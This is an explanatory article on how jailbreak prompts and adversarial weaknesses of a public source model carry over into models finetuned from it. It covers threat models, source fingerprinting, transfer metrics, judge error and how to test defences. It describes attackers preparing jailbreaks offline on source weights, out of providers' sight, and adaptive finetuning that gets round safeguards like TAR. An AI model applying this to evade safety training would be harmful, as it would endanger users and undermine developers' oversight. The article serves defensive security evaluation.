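# Preventing finetuned models from inheriting weaknesses of their source model

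## What a finetuned model takes over from its source

Finetuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples to make it good at a particular job. Most specialised language models are made this way. A company trains a public model further on its own data and puts the result into a product. The finetuned model keeps most of what the public model had learned, such as grammar, facts and the ability to follow instructions, but it often keeps the flaws too. An input that makes the public model misbehave may do the same to models finetuned from it, even if the finetuning data contained only insurance claims or school mathematics.

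The public model is the *source model*, and a model made by finetuning it is a *derived model*. An *inherited weakness* is a flaw of the source model that remains in the derived model.

### From pretraining to finetuning

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text but has not yet been trained to refuse any requests.

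Next, developers give the model safety training. They train it on instructions paired with good answers, including dangerous requests paired with refusals, and then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes answers that people prefer more likely. Most public chat models have already had this training before anyone finetunes them, but research papers still tend to call them "pretrained". *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a study of inherited jailbreaks, uses the word for eight source models, all of them chat or instruction-tuned versions with safety training.

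Finetuning starts from the source model's weights and changes them so as to minimise a loss over the new data set $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{k}\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the target answer and $y_k$ for its $k$-th token. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the target answer. The sum includes only the examples in $D$, so if these are all mathematics problems, the loss is the same whether the model would refuse a request for a weapon recipe or comply with it.

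Full finetuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Where the source model has a weight matrix $W$, the derived model uses $W + BA$, with $B$ tall and narrow and $A$ short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA trains about 65,500 if $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. People often share the added matrices on their own as an "adapter", which only works with the source model.

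### Jailbreak prompts, adversarial examples and backdoors

A *jailbreak prompt* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. People write some of these by hand, for instance as role-play, and search programs find others. An *adversarial example* is an input slightly altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a bird.

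Both kinds of flaw arise unintentionally in ordinary training. A *backdoor*, by contrast, is a behaviour that an attacker deliberately plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. Routine testing tends to miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally.

### What the attacker holds

Tan and colleagues describe a threat model with three parties. A distributor publishes the source model. A service provider finetunes it on private data and deploys the derived model without releasing its weights. An attacker wants prompts that jailbreak the derived model. The attacker has the source model's complete weights, and so can run it offline as often as needed, inspect its internal states, and finetune copies of it as stand-ins for the derived model. The attacker does not know the provider's data, training procedure or settings.

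Versions of the threat model differ in how much access the attacker has to the derived model. In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, Tan and colleagues let the attacker query the derived model and read its answers. A later version removes even this access, so the attacker prepares every prompt without contact with the target. Security researchers call full access to a model white-box, query access black-box and no contact no-box.

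A provider can't detect an attack by watching for suspicious queries, or slow it with rate limits, while the attacker is preparing it on their own copy of the source model. The same prompts can also work against other models with the same source, including some that nobody has deployed yet. Backdoors are slightly different, because the attacker, or somebody the attacker knows, tampered with the source model before the provider downloaded it.

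All this assumes that the attacker knows which source model the provider used. Providers sometimes disclose it, as Tan and colleagues note of Replit and Phind, two companies with AI products for programmers. In other cases the attacker has to guess, but there are few plausible candidates.

### How many models share a source

Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, lets uploaders record which model theirs derives from. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* to reconstruct a family network as of 3 February 2026. It contained 61,386 base models, 243,502 finetuned models and 270,177 adapters, or roughly eight derived models for each base model. The largest connected group held 43.7% of the network and spanned several families, including those of Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B.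 A small minority of models in the network have very many descendants, while most have few or none.

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, is now the most common starting point. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google. The autumn edition, Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), put the Qwen number above 170,000, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). These totals include compressed and converted copies as well as finetuned models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* uses a stricter count that leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer. It also shows finetuning concentrating further on the models of five organisations (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek), even though many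 more developers released open models in 2025.

Raw counts of derived models exaggerate how many people actually use. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, based on the platform's summer figures. The counts also omit the models that matter most for this threat, which are those that companies finetune privately and have no reason to upload.

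### Identifying the source from outside

An attacker who can query a finetuned model can identify its source model more reliably than by guessing. Tan and colleagues reported a success rate of over 90% in the first version of their paper. More recent measurements in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) suggest that the rate depends heavily on the detection method and on how the target is set up.

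One method selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently chooses the same wrong option, regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom does. It then asks the suspect model the same questions and counts the matching answers. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the source on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which comes from the same developer but was not derived from that source, matched on 10, about what random guessing among four options would give.

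In a test on 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. When the researchers varied the deployment, with different system prompts, document retrieval and sampling settings, it recognised 93.5%. An older method, Model Provenance Testing, scored 19.4% on the 770 pairs. Much of that failure came from a format mismatch, because many fingerprints used raw text while the suspect models received chat-formatted prompts. When the fingerprints and the prompts both used raw text, the best older method reached 81.6%.

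Building a fingerprint of a candidate source took about four and a half minutes and checking a suspect model against it took 38 seconds, so an attacker could test a dozen candidates in about an hour. The method identifies the source's family, not the exact checkpoint, because the benchmark treats any two members of a family as related. Zhang and colleagues did not test providers who try to disguise their model's answers. They designed the method for licensing disputes and accountability, but an attacker could use it too, so a provider should not count on keeping the source secret.

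So far, the evidence that attackers can exploit inherited weaknesses comes from experiments, though these closely resemble ordinary commercial practice. Tan and colleagues report no case of anyone using an inherited weakness against a real product, and every target in their experiments was a model they had finetuned themselves. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) lists real-world examples of harm passed on from pretraining, some of them from news reports, but its entry on security vulnerabilities cites only research papers.

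### Two neighbouring problems

A finetuned model can also be unsafe because of two problems it did not inherit from its source. Their symptoms resemble those of inherited weaknesses, and discussions of finetuning safety often fail to distinguish them.

| Problem | Source model | Derived model | Where the flaw comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited weakness | Fails under a given attack | Fails under the same attack | The source model |
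| Safety lost through finetuning | Refuses a plainly worded harmful request | Complies with it | The finetuning, even on harmless data |
| Poisoned finetuning data | Behaves normally when the trigger appears | Shows the planted behaviour | Examples that someone slipped into the finetuning set |

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) in which finetuning on only ten examples, adversarially designed or even benign, weakened a model's safety training for less than 20 US cents. A model weakened this way will answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt.

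The remedies also differ. Screening the finetuning data can keep out poisoned examples, but it does nothing about a jailbreak prompt that already worked on the source model. A high rate of successful attacks on a finetuned model doesn't prove inheritance either, since a model that has lost its safety training will fail under attacks wherever they were developed. To attribute a weakness to the source model, a tester has to show that the source model had it and that it survived finetuning.

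### Repair and transfer blocking

Defences against inheritance have one of two goals. Suppose a bank finetunes a public model to answer customers' questions, and an attacker has found a string of text that jailbreaks both the public model and the bank's.

*Repair* removes the weakness from the bank's model. The attacker's string stops working, and anyone who obtained the bank's weights and searched them for a new string of that kind would find none, or at least have a much harder time finding one. *Transfer blocking* only stops attacks prepared on the public model, including the attacker's string, from working on the bank's model. A search run directly on the bank's weights may turn up a new string as easily as before.

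Transfer blocking can be enough for a bank that keeps its weights private, because the attacker in this threat model can develop attacks only on the public model. It offers little protection to a developer who publishes the derived model. Attackers who can send the derived model many queries are an intermediate case, since they can search for new prompts on it directly and don't need transfer. Readers can therefore conclude little from a claim that a defence "stops" inherited attacks unless they know which model the testers used to prepare their attacks.

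### How the question arose

Researchers working on image classifiers were the first to encounter this problem, which they called *defect inheritance*. Binhang Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, give the example of a developer who wants to recognise 200 species of bird. The developer takes a public classifier trained on 1,000 classes of object, 59 of them birds, and finetunes it on bird photographs. Altered images that fool the public classifier are still likely to fool the bird classifier. They attribute this to the developer reusing all the weights, including irrelevant ones that the new data set is usually too small to change much. Their solution was to remove the irrelevant weights before finetuning.

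Chen and colleagues widened the question in 2024. They introduced the term *catastrophic inheritance* for the harmful effects that a large model passes on to later tasks from flawed pretraining data, and wrote it as a function:

$$CI = g\big(D_{down},\; f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}),\; A_{down}\big)$$

The inner part, $f$, is the pretrained model, produced by training a model $M$ on the data $D_{up}$ with the algorithm $A_{up}$. The outer function, $g$, is the harm that appears after someone adapts this model with new data $D_{down}$ and a finetuning algorithm $A_{down}$. The formula shows what the harm depends on, though nobody can compute a number from it. A finetuner controls only two of the five items, the new data and the finetuning algorithm.

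The definition covers much besides security, including social bias, memorised private data and poor performance in languages other than English. But it leaves out some inherited weaknesses, because it traces every harm to the pretraining data, and a jailbreak may equally exploit a gap left by safety training. On security, Chen and colleagues relied on Ziqi Zhang and colleagues (2022), who found that finetuned models inherit adversarial and backdoor vulnerabilities with a probability of about 50%. The table of examples in Chen and colleagues' paper makes the stronger claim of "at least 50%". They only conjectured that jailbreaks "may also relate to pre-training biases", and they described methods for mitigating inheritance as largely undeveloped.

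In December 2025, Tan and colleagues tested the conjecture about jailbreaks and found that jailbreak prompts made on a finetuned model's source generally transferred to it better than prompts made on unrelated models. They left a defence to future work in the first version of their paper. In the later version, they propose making a secret change to the source model's weights before finetuning to block this transfer.

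## How to test whether a weakness was inherited

A jailbreak prompt can work on both a source model and its derived model without the weakness being inherited. Finetuning may have damaged the derived model's safety training, or the prompt may work on most language models. A test for inheritance has to rule out both explanations. A test of a defence also has to distinguish between removing the weakness from the derived model and stopping attacks developed on the source model from transferring to it.

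### The procedure

1. Take a fixed set of harmful requests and search for a jailbreak prompt for each one, using only the source model. Record which prompts succeed there. Also send the plain requests, without any jailbreak, to both models.
2. Run the same prompts, unchanged, on the derived model.
3. As a control, make prompts for the same requests on several unrelated models, with the same method and the same effort, and run these on the derived model too.
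4. Search for new prompts directly on the derived model's weights.
5. Measure how well the derived model does its ordinary job.
6. If the derived model has a defence, repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows how the defence works.

The plain requests in step 1 show whether finetuning damaged the safety training. If the source refuses nearly all of them and the derived model answers many, a high success rate in step 2 is poor evidence of inheritance. Step 5 catches models that answer everything with gibberish, which would otherwise pass every jailbreak test.

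The same steps work for adversarial examples, with altered images or sentences in place of prompts. Testing for backdoors requires other methods, because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger and therefore has no attack to start from.

### Three measures

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the attack prompts and $f(x_i)$ a model's answer to one of them. A judge $J$, usually another AI model, gives 1 to an answer that carries out the harmful request and 0 to any other. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that succeed on one model:

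$$\mathrm{ASR}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

The transfer success rate (TSR) is the share that succeed both on the model $s$ where the attacker made them and on the derived model $d$:

$$\mathrm{TSR}(s\to d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(f_s(x_i)\big)\cdot J\big(f_d(x_i)\big)$$

The product is 1 only if the prompt works on both models, so the TSR can't exceed the source model's ASR. Dividing the TSR by the source model's ASR gives the share of prompts working on the source model that also work on the finetuned model.

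The own-source gap compares prompts made on the true source $s$ with prompts made on $M$ unrelated models $u_1,\dots,u_M$:

$$G(d)=\mathrm{TSR}(s\to d)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TSR}(u_m\to d)$$

If 70% of the source's prompts transfer and 60% of the unrelated models' prompts do, the gap is 10 percentage points. The 60% is roughly what an attacker could achieve without knowing the source model.

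The right measure for the direct attacks in step 4 is the ASR on the derived model. A prompt made in these attacks may jailbreak the derived model but fail on the source model, and the TSR would count that as a failure.

| Attacks made on the source | Attacks made on unrelated models | Attacks made on the derived model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Fail | Succeed | Inherited weakness |
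| Succeed | Succeed about as often | Succeed | Weakness common to many models |
| Fail | Fail | Succeed | Transfer blocking only |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Repair, if steps 5 and 6 also go well |

Step 2 can show that a defence blocks transfer, but only step 4 can show repair.

### The main experiment on jailbreaks

Tan and colleagues carried out most of these steps on eight source models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b, Llama-3-8b, Qwen-7b, Qwen2.5-7b, Gemma-7b, DeepSeek-7b and Baichuan2-7b. They finetuned each model separately on five public data sets of 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics. In the main experiments, they trained all the weights for one pass over the data, which gave 40 derived models.

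The attacks tried to get models to comply with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Without an attack, the source models and the models finetuned from them almost never complied, so finetuning had left ordinary refusals largely intact.

Llama-2-13b-chat judged each answer using the request and a set of rules, one of which excluded vague or very short answers. Two people then checked 50 answers that the judge had counted as successes, all from Llama-2-7b finetuned on Alpaca. They found that 37 contained specific, usable harmful content, 13 went along with the request but were vague or incomplete, and none were gibberish. If these proportions hold for all the successes on that model, its TSR falls from 69% to about 51% when only usable answers count. The check could not find successes that the judge had missed, because the sample contained no answers marked as failures.

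Their strongest attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), uses the source model's internal states to guide its search for prompts. The table shows its results, in per cent, against models with no defence. The last four columns cover only the models finetuned on Alpaca. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits, here 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that a model needs fewer computing resources to run.

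| Source model | ASR on source | Mean TSR, five tasks | Working prompts that survived | Full finetuning | LoRA | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 87 | 69.6 | 80 | 69 | 72 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama-2-13b | 82 | 62.6 | 76 | 62 | 66 | 62 | 57 |
| Llama-3-8b | 96 | 75.8 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-7b | 100 | 89.0 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 79 |
| Qwen-7b | 92 | 71.0 | 77 | 76 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
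| Qwen2.5-7b | 100 | 86.2 | 86 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 80 |
| Gemma-7b | 100 | 67.2 | 67 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Baichuan2-7b | 99 | 85.6 | 86 | 82 | 84 | 80 | 82 |

Between 62.6% and 89.0% of the prompts worked on both models, and at least two thirds of those that worked on the source still worked after finetuning. LoRA made no useful difference. TSR averaged 77.0% with LoRA and 75.1% with full finetuning, and it was at least as high with LoRA for every source model. With quantisation, TSR averaged 76.3% at 8-bit and 73.5% at 4-bit. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes over the data also had little effect, though Tan and colleagues tried this only on Llama-2-7b finetuned on Alpaca.

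The rates were somewhat lower for the two largest models, at 59.2% for Llama-2-70b and 54.8% for Llama-3-70b. Tan and colleagues finetuned these only with LoRA, so the effect of full finetuning on models of that size is unknown. The rates also varied with the set of harmful requests. The averages for the eight main source models ranged from 54.4% to 88.2% on a second set, HarmBench, and from 68.8% to 93.4% on a third, MaliciousInstruct.

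Tan and colleagues also attacked the derived models directly, using two older search programs, GCG and AutoDAN. On the Llama-2-7b derivatives, GCG succeeded 47.4% of the time when it searched on the derived model and 24.4% when it searched on the source. AutoDAN's rates were 15.8% and 6.2%. PGP did better than either program, with a success rate of 70%, even though it searched only on the source and had no access to the derived models. A tester who ran only GCG in step 4 would therefore have underestimated these models' weakness. The failure of a direct attack is evidence of repair only if that attack is at least as strong as the transferred one.

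### Inherited, or common to many models?

The results of the control in step 3 differ greatly between the two versions of the study. In the first version, Tan and colleagues attacked five derivatives of Llama-2-7b with prompts made on five other models. These prompts succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, while prompts made on Llama-2-7b itself succeeded 54% to 69% of the time. Even prompts made on Llama-2-13b, a larger model from the same family, succeeded no more than 4% of the time.

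In the revision, many mismatched pairs exceeded 60%. Prompts made on Llama-2-13b transferred worst, at about 37% on average, while those made on the two Qwen models and Llama-3-8b did well against most targets. Matching the source to the target still usually gave the best result, but prompts made on Qwen-7b beat the matched score against DeepSeek's derivative.

The own-source gap shows how much the versions differ. The revision's comparison used models finetuned on Alpaca, so the matched rates below are averages from the full-finetuning column above. The last row leaves out Llama-2-13b's own derivative.

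| Comparison | Own source | Other source | Own-source gap | Other source's rate as a share of own source's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 60.4% | 0.9% | 59.5 points | 2% |
| Revision, a mismatched pair at 60% | 75.1% | 60% | 15 points | 80% |
| Revision, prompts made on Llama-2-13b | 77.0% | 37% | 40 points | 48% |

According to the first version's numbers, practically the whole effect is inheritance. In the revised numbers, about half to four fifths of the success comes from weaknesses that many models share, and the rest depends on having the right source. The inherited part is even smaller for the pairs above 60%.

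The most likely reason is the change of search method. The first version used a gradient-based search, which adjusts individual tokens and tends to produce odd strings closely fitted to one model. The revision's main attack mutates whole prompts and produces readable text, often role-play, that may well work on other models too. One comparison in the revision fits this explanation. Gradient-based prompts made jointly on two models from the Llama 2 family succeeded on 38.4% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7b's derivatives, but on only 10.4% on average against derivatives of the other seven sources. However, the attack also changed in other ways, so the search method may not explain the whole difference.

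Independent evidence comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, using three random seeds per mixture to vary the starting weights and the order of the training data. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the data in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers to each prompt. For each pair of models, they compared how often each prompt got past the refusals.

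Two copies of the same pretrained model broke on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same data and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The particular pattern of weaknesses thus depends mostly on the individual pretraining run. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs of copies, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

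Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and ran them on others. These prompts worked 99.4% as often on a copy of that model and 91.9% as often on a model with different pretraining data. The strongest prompts are therefore weak evidence of ancestry, even where the full pattern across prompts is strong evidence. The revised results of Tan and colleagues are similar.

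The comparison is limited because Chang and colleagues used ready-made prompts from public collections rather than prompts optimised against a particular model. Their copies also differed only in the order of the safety-training examples. Finetuning a chat model for a new job is a much larger change, so the 0.984 is weak evidence of how much of the pattern a derived model would keep.

The size of the gap affects which defences a provider should try. If most of the success comes from common weaknesses, hiding the source or switching to another one will not help much. A defence that only makes the derived model as different from its source as an unrelated model is should lower the TSR to the control level and no further, so a larger fall needs another explanation.

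### How large a difference means anything

Each TSR for a single derived model above rests on 100 prompts. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $N$ prompts is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times 0.31}{100}}\approx 0.046$$

At a measured rate of 69% on 100 prompts, the standard error is about 4.6 points, and the 95% range runs from roughly 60% to 78%. If a defence lowers the measured rate on one model from 69% to 66%, the 3-point fall could easily be due to chance. With a separate set of 100 prompts for each measurement, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so a fall would have to reach about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. A 3-point fall would only just reach that threshold with about 1,800 prompts per model.

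Running the same prompts before and after finetuning is more efficient than using different prompts, because the tester can count how many switched between working and failing. Even so, a difference of three prompts out of 100 is too small to show a real change. The clearest case is that three prompts stop working and no new ones start, but chance alone would make all three change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

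Averaging over five derived models reduces the error less than the 500 answers suggest, because they come from only 100 requests, and a request that is hard to jailbreak on one derived model is probably hard on the others. For an average of about 69%, the standard error is between 2.1 points, if the answers are independent, and 4.6 points, if all five results for a request are always the same. For any one source, the LoRA, fully finetuned and quantised models differ by at most 9 points, less than the roughly 13 points needed to distinguish a difference from chance with separate sets of prompts. The first version's own-source gap of nearly 60 points is far above that threshold.

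### Seeds, settings and prompt formats

Sampling error is easy to calculate, but a test can also mislead in less obvious ways. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found several that make a safeguard look better than it is. They re-tested RepNoise and TAR, two methods designed to keep a model safe even when an attacker finetunes it. Inherited weaknesses are a different threat, but a test for them can go wrong in the same ways.

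The original RepNoise test had no randomness because the code presented the finetuning data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the same attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as one with no protection. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third partly succeeded, raising the model's score to about 45% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Over five runs, each of the three attacks exceeded 60% at least once. The published numbers were within the range of the new ones, so they were real results from runs that happened to favor the defense. Replacing the researchers' own training code with a widely used program also made the attacks more reliable.

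In an inheritance test, the provider's finetuning and the attacker's search for prompts both involve chance, so a single run of each can miss a weakness that a second would find. A tester should repeat both and report the worst case along with the average. In an average, good results on many similar attacks can hide a failure on the one an attacker would choose. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of one finetuning method on one data set.

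Prompt format can matter as much as the seed. An early version of TAR scored close to guessing on the biology test when given the questions as raw text. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45%. Finetuning often changes a model's format, so a prompt may fail on the derived model only because the tester formatted it differently. Tan and colleagues tested one such change by finetuning Llama-2-7b on Alpaca in two formats. The TSR was 69% with one and 73% with the other, a difference well within sampling error.

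A later version of TAR fixed the format problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also lost performance on a wider range of tasks than its developers had tested. Performance on the finetuning task alone is therefore too narrow a measure for step 5. A bank's model, for example, should still answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to recognise a fraudulent transfer.

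Each model in the comparison must also get the same number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They also sent Llama-2-7b 50 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. None succeeded with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, half succeeded according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An attacker who tries each prompt once on the source model and ten times on the derived model could therefore make the derived model appear to have a new weakness.

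### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on three models and scored the answers with three judges. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a judge that scored specificity and convincingness. One reason for the gap was that many answers only translated the request back into English. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed did this, without refusing or including anything harmful.

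More sophisticated judges also make many mistakes. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a panel of AI judges passed 16.4% of the answers that broke the rules and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. If a judge erred at those rates on every model, the measured ASR would be

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}}=0.379+0.457\times\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{true}}$$

A poor judge can make two very different models look more alike than they are. With this judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score 38%, and a true difference of 40 points between two models would shrink to 18. Tan and colleagues used a different judge, and their human check suggests that it wrongly labeled harmless answers as harmful less often, at least on one derived model.

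Errors that differ between models are harder to correct. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally vulnerable systems score 60% and 46% on average, only because the judge scores one system's answers less accurately than the other's. Finetuning can easily create such a difference, since a model trained on short mathematical solutions may answer in a style that the judge scores less accurately. The judge's accuracy can also depend on the type of attack. Nonsense strings from gradient-based attacks may produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance, which would distort a comparison with readable prompts.

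A tester can reduce the problem by having people label a sample of answers from the source, the derived model and each control, including answers that the judge marked as failed attacks. The labels give the judge's rates of false alarms and missed successes for each group. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods and reports the two rates separately, because false alarms raise the measured success rate and missed successes lower it.

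### Attackers who know the defence

Testers often try a new defence only against attacks that existed before it, but a real attacker may read the paper about the defence and look for a way around it. Step 6 therefore requires an *adaptive attack*, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Many defences that stop the usual attacks are easy to get around once the attacker knows how they work.

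Qi and colleagues, for example, studied why some finetuning attacks failed against TAR. They found that the first few training steps produced very large updates, which apparently wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. When they used a gentler training schedule that avoided these updates, the attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. The defence had made finetuning unstable but had not removed the knowledge. In another test, finetuning on material unrelated to biological weapons also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge.

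Attackers in this setting have the source model's weights, so they can adapt to a published defence by applying it to their own copy, finetuning that copy on public data as a stand-in for the provider's model, and searching for attack prompts on it. A test of transfer blocking should therefore include prompts made on such a stand-in as well as prompts made on the untouched source. If the defence relies on a secret, as the weight change proposed by Tan and colleagues does, the tester should give the simulated attacker everything except the secret, allow several guesses at it, and report the result of the best guess.

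To test a claim that a weakness has been repaired, testers need to give the simulated attacker the finetuned model's weights and a description of the defence. They should also let the attacker change methods, since a model trained to resist one kind of prompt may still fail on another. Even if the model withstands every attack, the result is evidence only about the attacks they tried, so a useful report lists each attack with the attacker's level of access and number of attempts.

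## Why ordinary finetuning leaves weaknesses in place

With PGP, the main attack Tan and colleagues used, at least two thirds of the jailbreak prompts that worked on each source model still worked after finetuning, on average across five tasks. This happens mainly because finetuning fits a model to the new data, and any effect on its other behaviour is incidental. If nothing in the data conflicts with a weakness, training doesn't act against it. A few lines of algebra prove this for a model with two weights, but the proof holds only roughly for a language model with billions, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

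### A model with two weights

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights after each example in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target $y_t$, then step $t$ is

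$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(w_t\cdot x_t-y_t)\,x_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The part in brackets is a single number, so each step only adds some multiple of the input $x_t$ to the weights. Now take a direction $v$ at right angles to all the finetuning inputs, so that $x_t\cdot v=0$ for every example. Adding up the steps gives

$$w_T\cdot v=w_0\cdot v-\eta\sum_{t}(w_t\cdot x_t-y_t)\,(x_t\cdot v)=w_0\cdot v$$

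The finetuned model responds to $v$ exactly as the source model did, no matter how long the training lasts.

Suppose the source model has the weights (2, 3), every finetuning input is (1, 0) and the target is always 0. The source model's output is 2, so the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the error, taking the first weight from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and eventually to 0. The second weight never changes, because the second number in every input is 0. Training ends at (0, 3), and the model makes no errors on the finetuning data.

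An attacker now adds (0, 1) to an input. The source model's output rises from 2 to 5, and the derived model's output rises from 0 to 3. Both outputs rise by 3, so finetuning has not weakened the attack.

Like (0, 3), any weights of the form (0, $c$) fit the data perfectly, and the starting point alone determines which of them training reaches. A source model with the weights (5, −1) would have ended at (0, −1), and the same attack would have lowered its output by 1. This is why knowing the source model helps an attacker. It also fits Chang and colleagues' finding that a model's pattern of weaknesses depends mostly on its individual pretraining run.

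Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that the data don't use. In principle this would remove the weakness, but it works far too slowly. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 examples, so one pass over their 20,000 Alpaca examples took 1,250 steps. With a decay setting of 0.1, a common choice, an unused weight would keep this share of its size:

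$$(1-0.00001\times 0.1)^{1250}\approx 0.9988$$

The weight shrinks by about 0.1%, from 3 to 2.996. Halving it would take about 693,000 steps, or some 555 passes over the data.

Real data rarely have exactly zero component in a direction, but a small component makes little difference in this model. If every input is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), gradient descent ends at about (−0.28, 2.77). The output on the finetuning data is again 0, and the attack is still 92% as strong.

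### From two weights to billions

In language models, the embedding of an unused token is a close counterpart to the unused weight. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, in a large table. In many models, a training step changes a token's entry only if the token occurs in the examples for that step. A token that never occurs in the finetuning data therefore keeps the source model's embedding, apart from weight decay. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a set of school mathematics problems uses only some of them. If a jailbreak string consists of odd fragments that none of these problems contains, the derived model has the same embeddings for those fragments as the source model.

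Some models, including Gemma, are exceptions because they use the same embedding table both to read tokens and to predict them. Each prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so each training step slightly changes every entry in the table. LoRA is an exception in the other direction because it usually leaves the table unchanged. Tan and colleagues applied LoRA to only two kinds of weight matrix in the attention layers, so their LoRA models kept the source model's exact embeddings for every token.

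The exact result does not hold for the layers after the embedding table. Each layer passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, to the next layer. The gradient for a weight matrix is built from the hidden states that enter it, much as the gradient in the linear model is built from the inputs. But the hidden states of a model like Llama-2-7b have 4,096 dimensions, and 20,000 examples contain far more tokens than that, so finetuning probably changes the weights at least slightly in every direction. All tokens also pass through the same later layers, so finetuning on mathematics can change how the model responds to an unrelated jailbreak prompt.

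How much of a weakness survives finetuning also depends on the training method. Most developers finetune language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. In the example with the inputs (1, 0.1), an idealised version of Adam moves both weights by the same amount at each step and ends at about (−0.09, 0.91). The attack then keeps 30% of its force, compared with 92% under plain gradient descent. With the inputs (1, 0), the second gradient is zero, so Adam leaves the second weight at 3, as gradient descent does.

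Even in a linear model, LoRA can change the model in directions that the data never used, because one of its two added matrices usually starts with random entries. These changes have no particular relation to the weakness, so they are as likely to strengthen it as to reduce it. This may be one reason LoRA and full finetuning gave such similar transfer rates.

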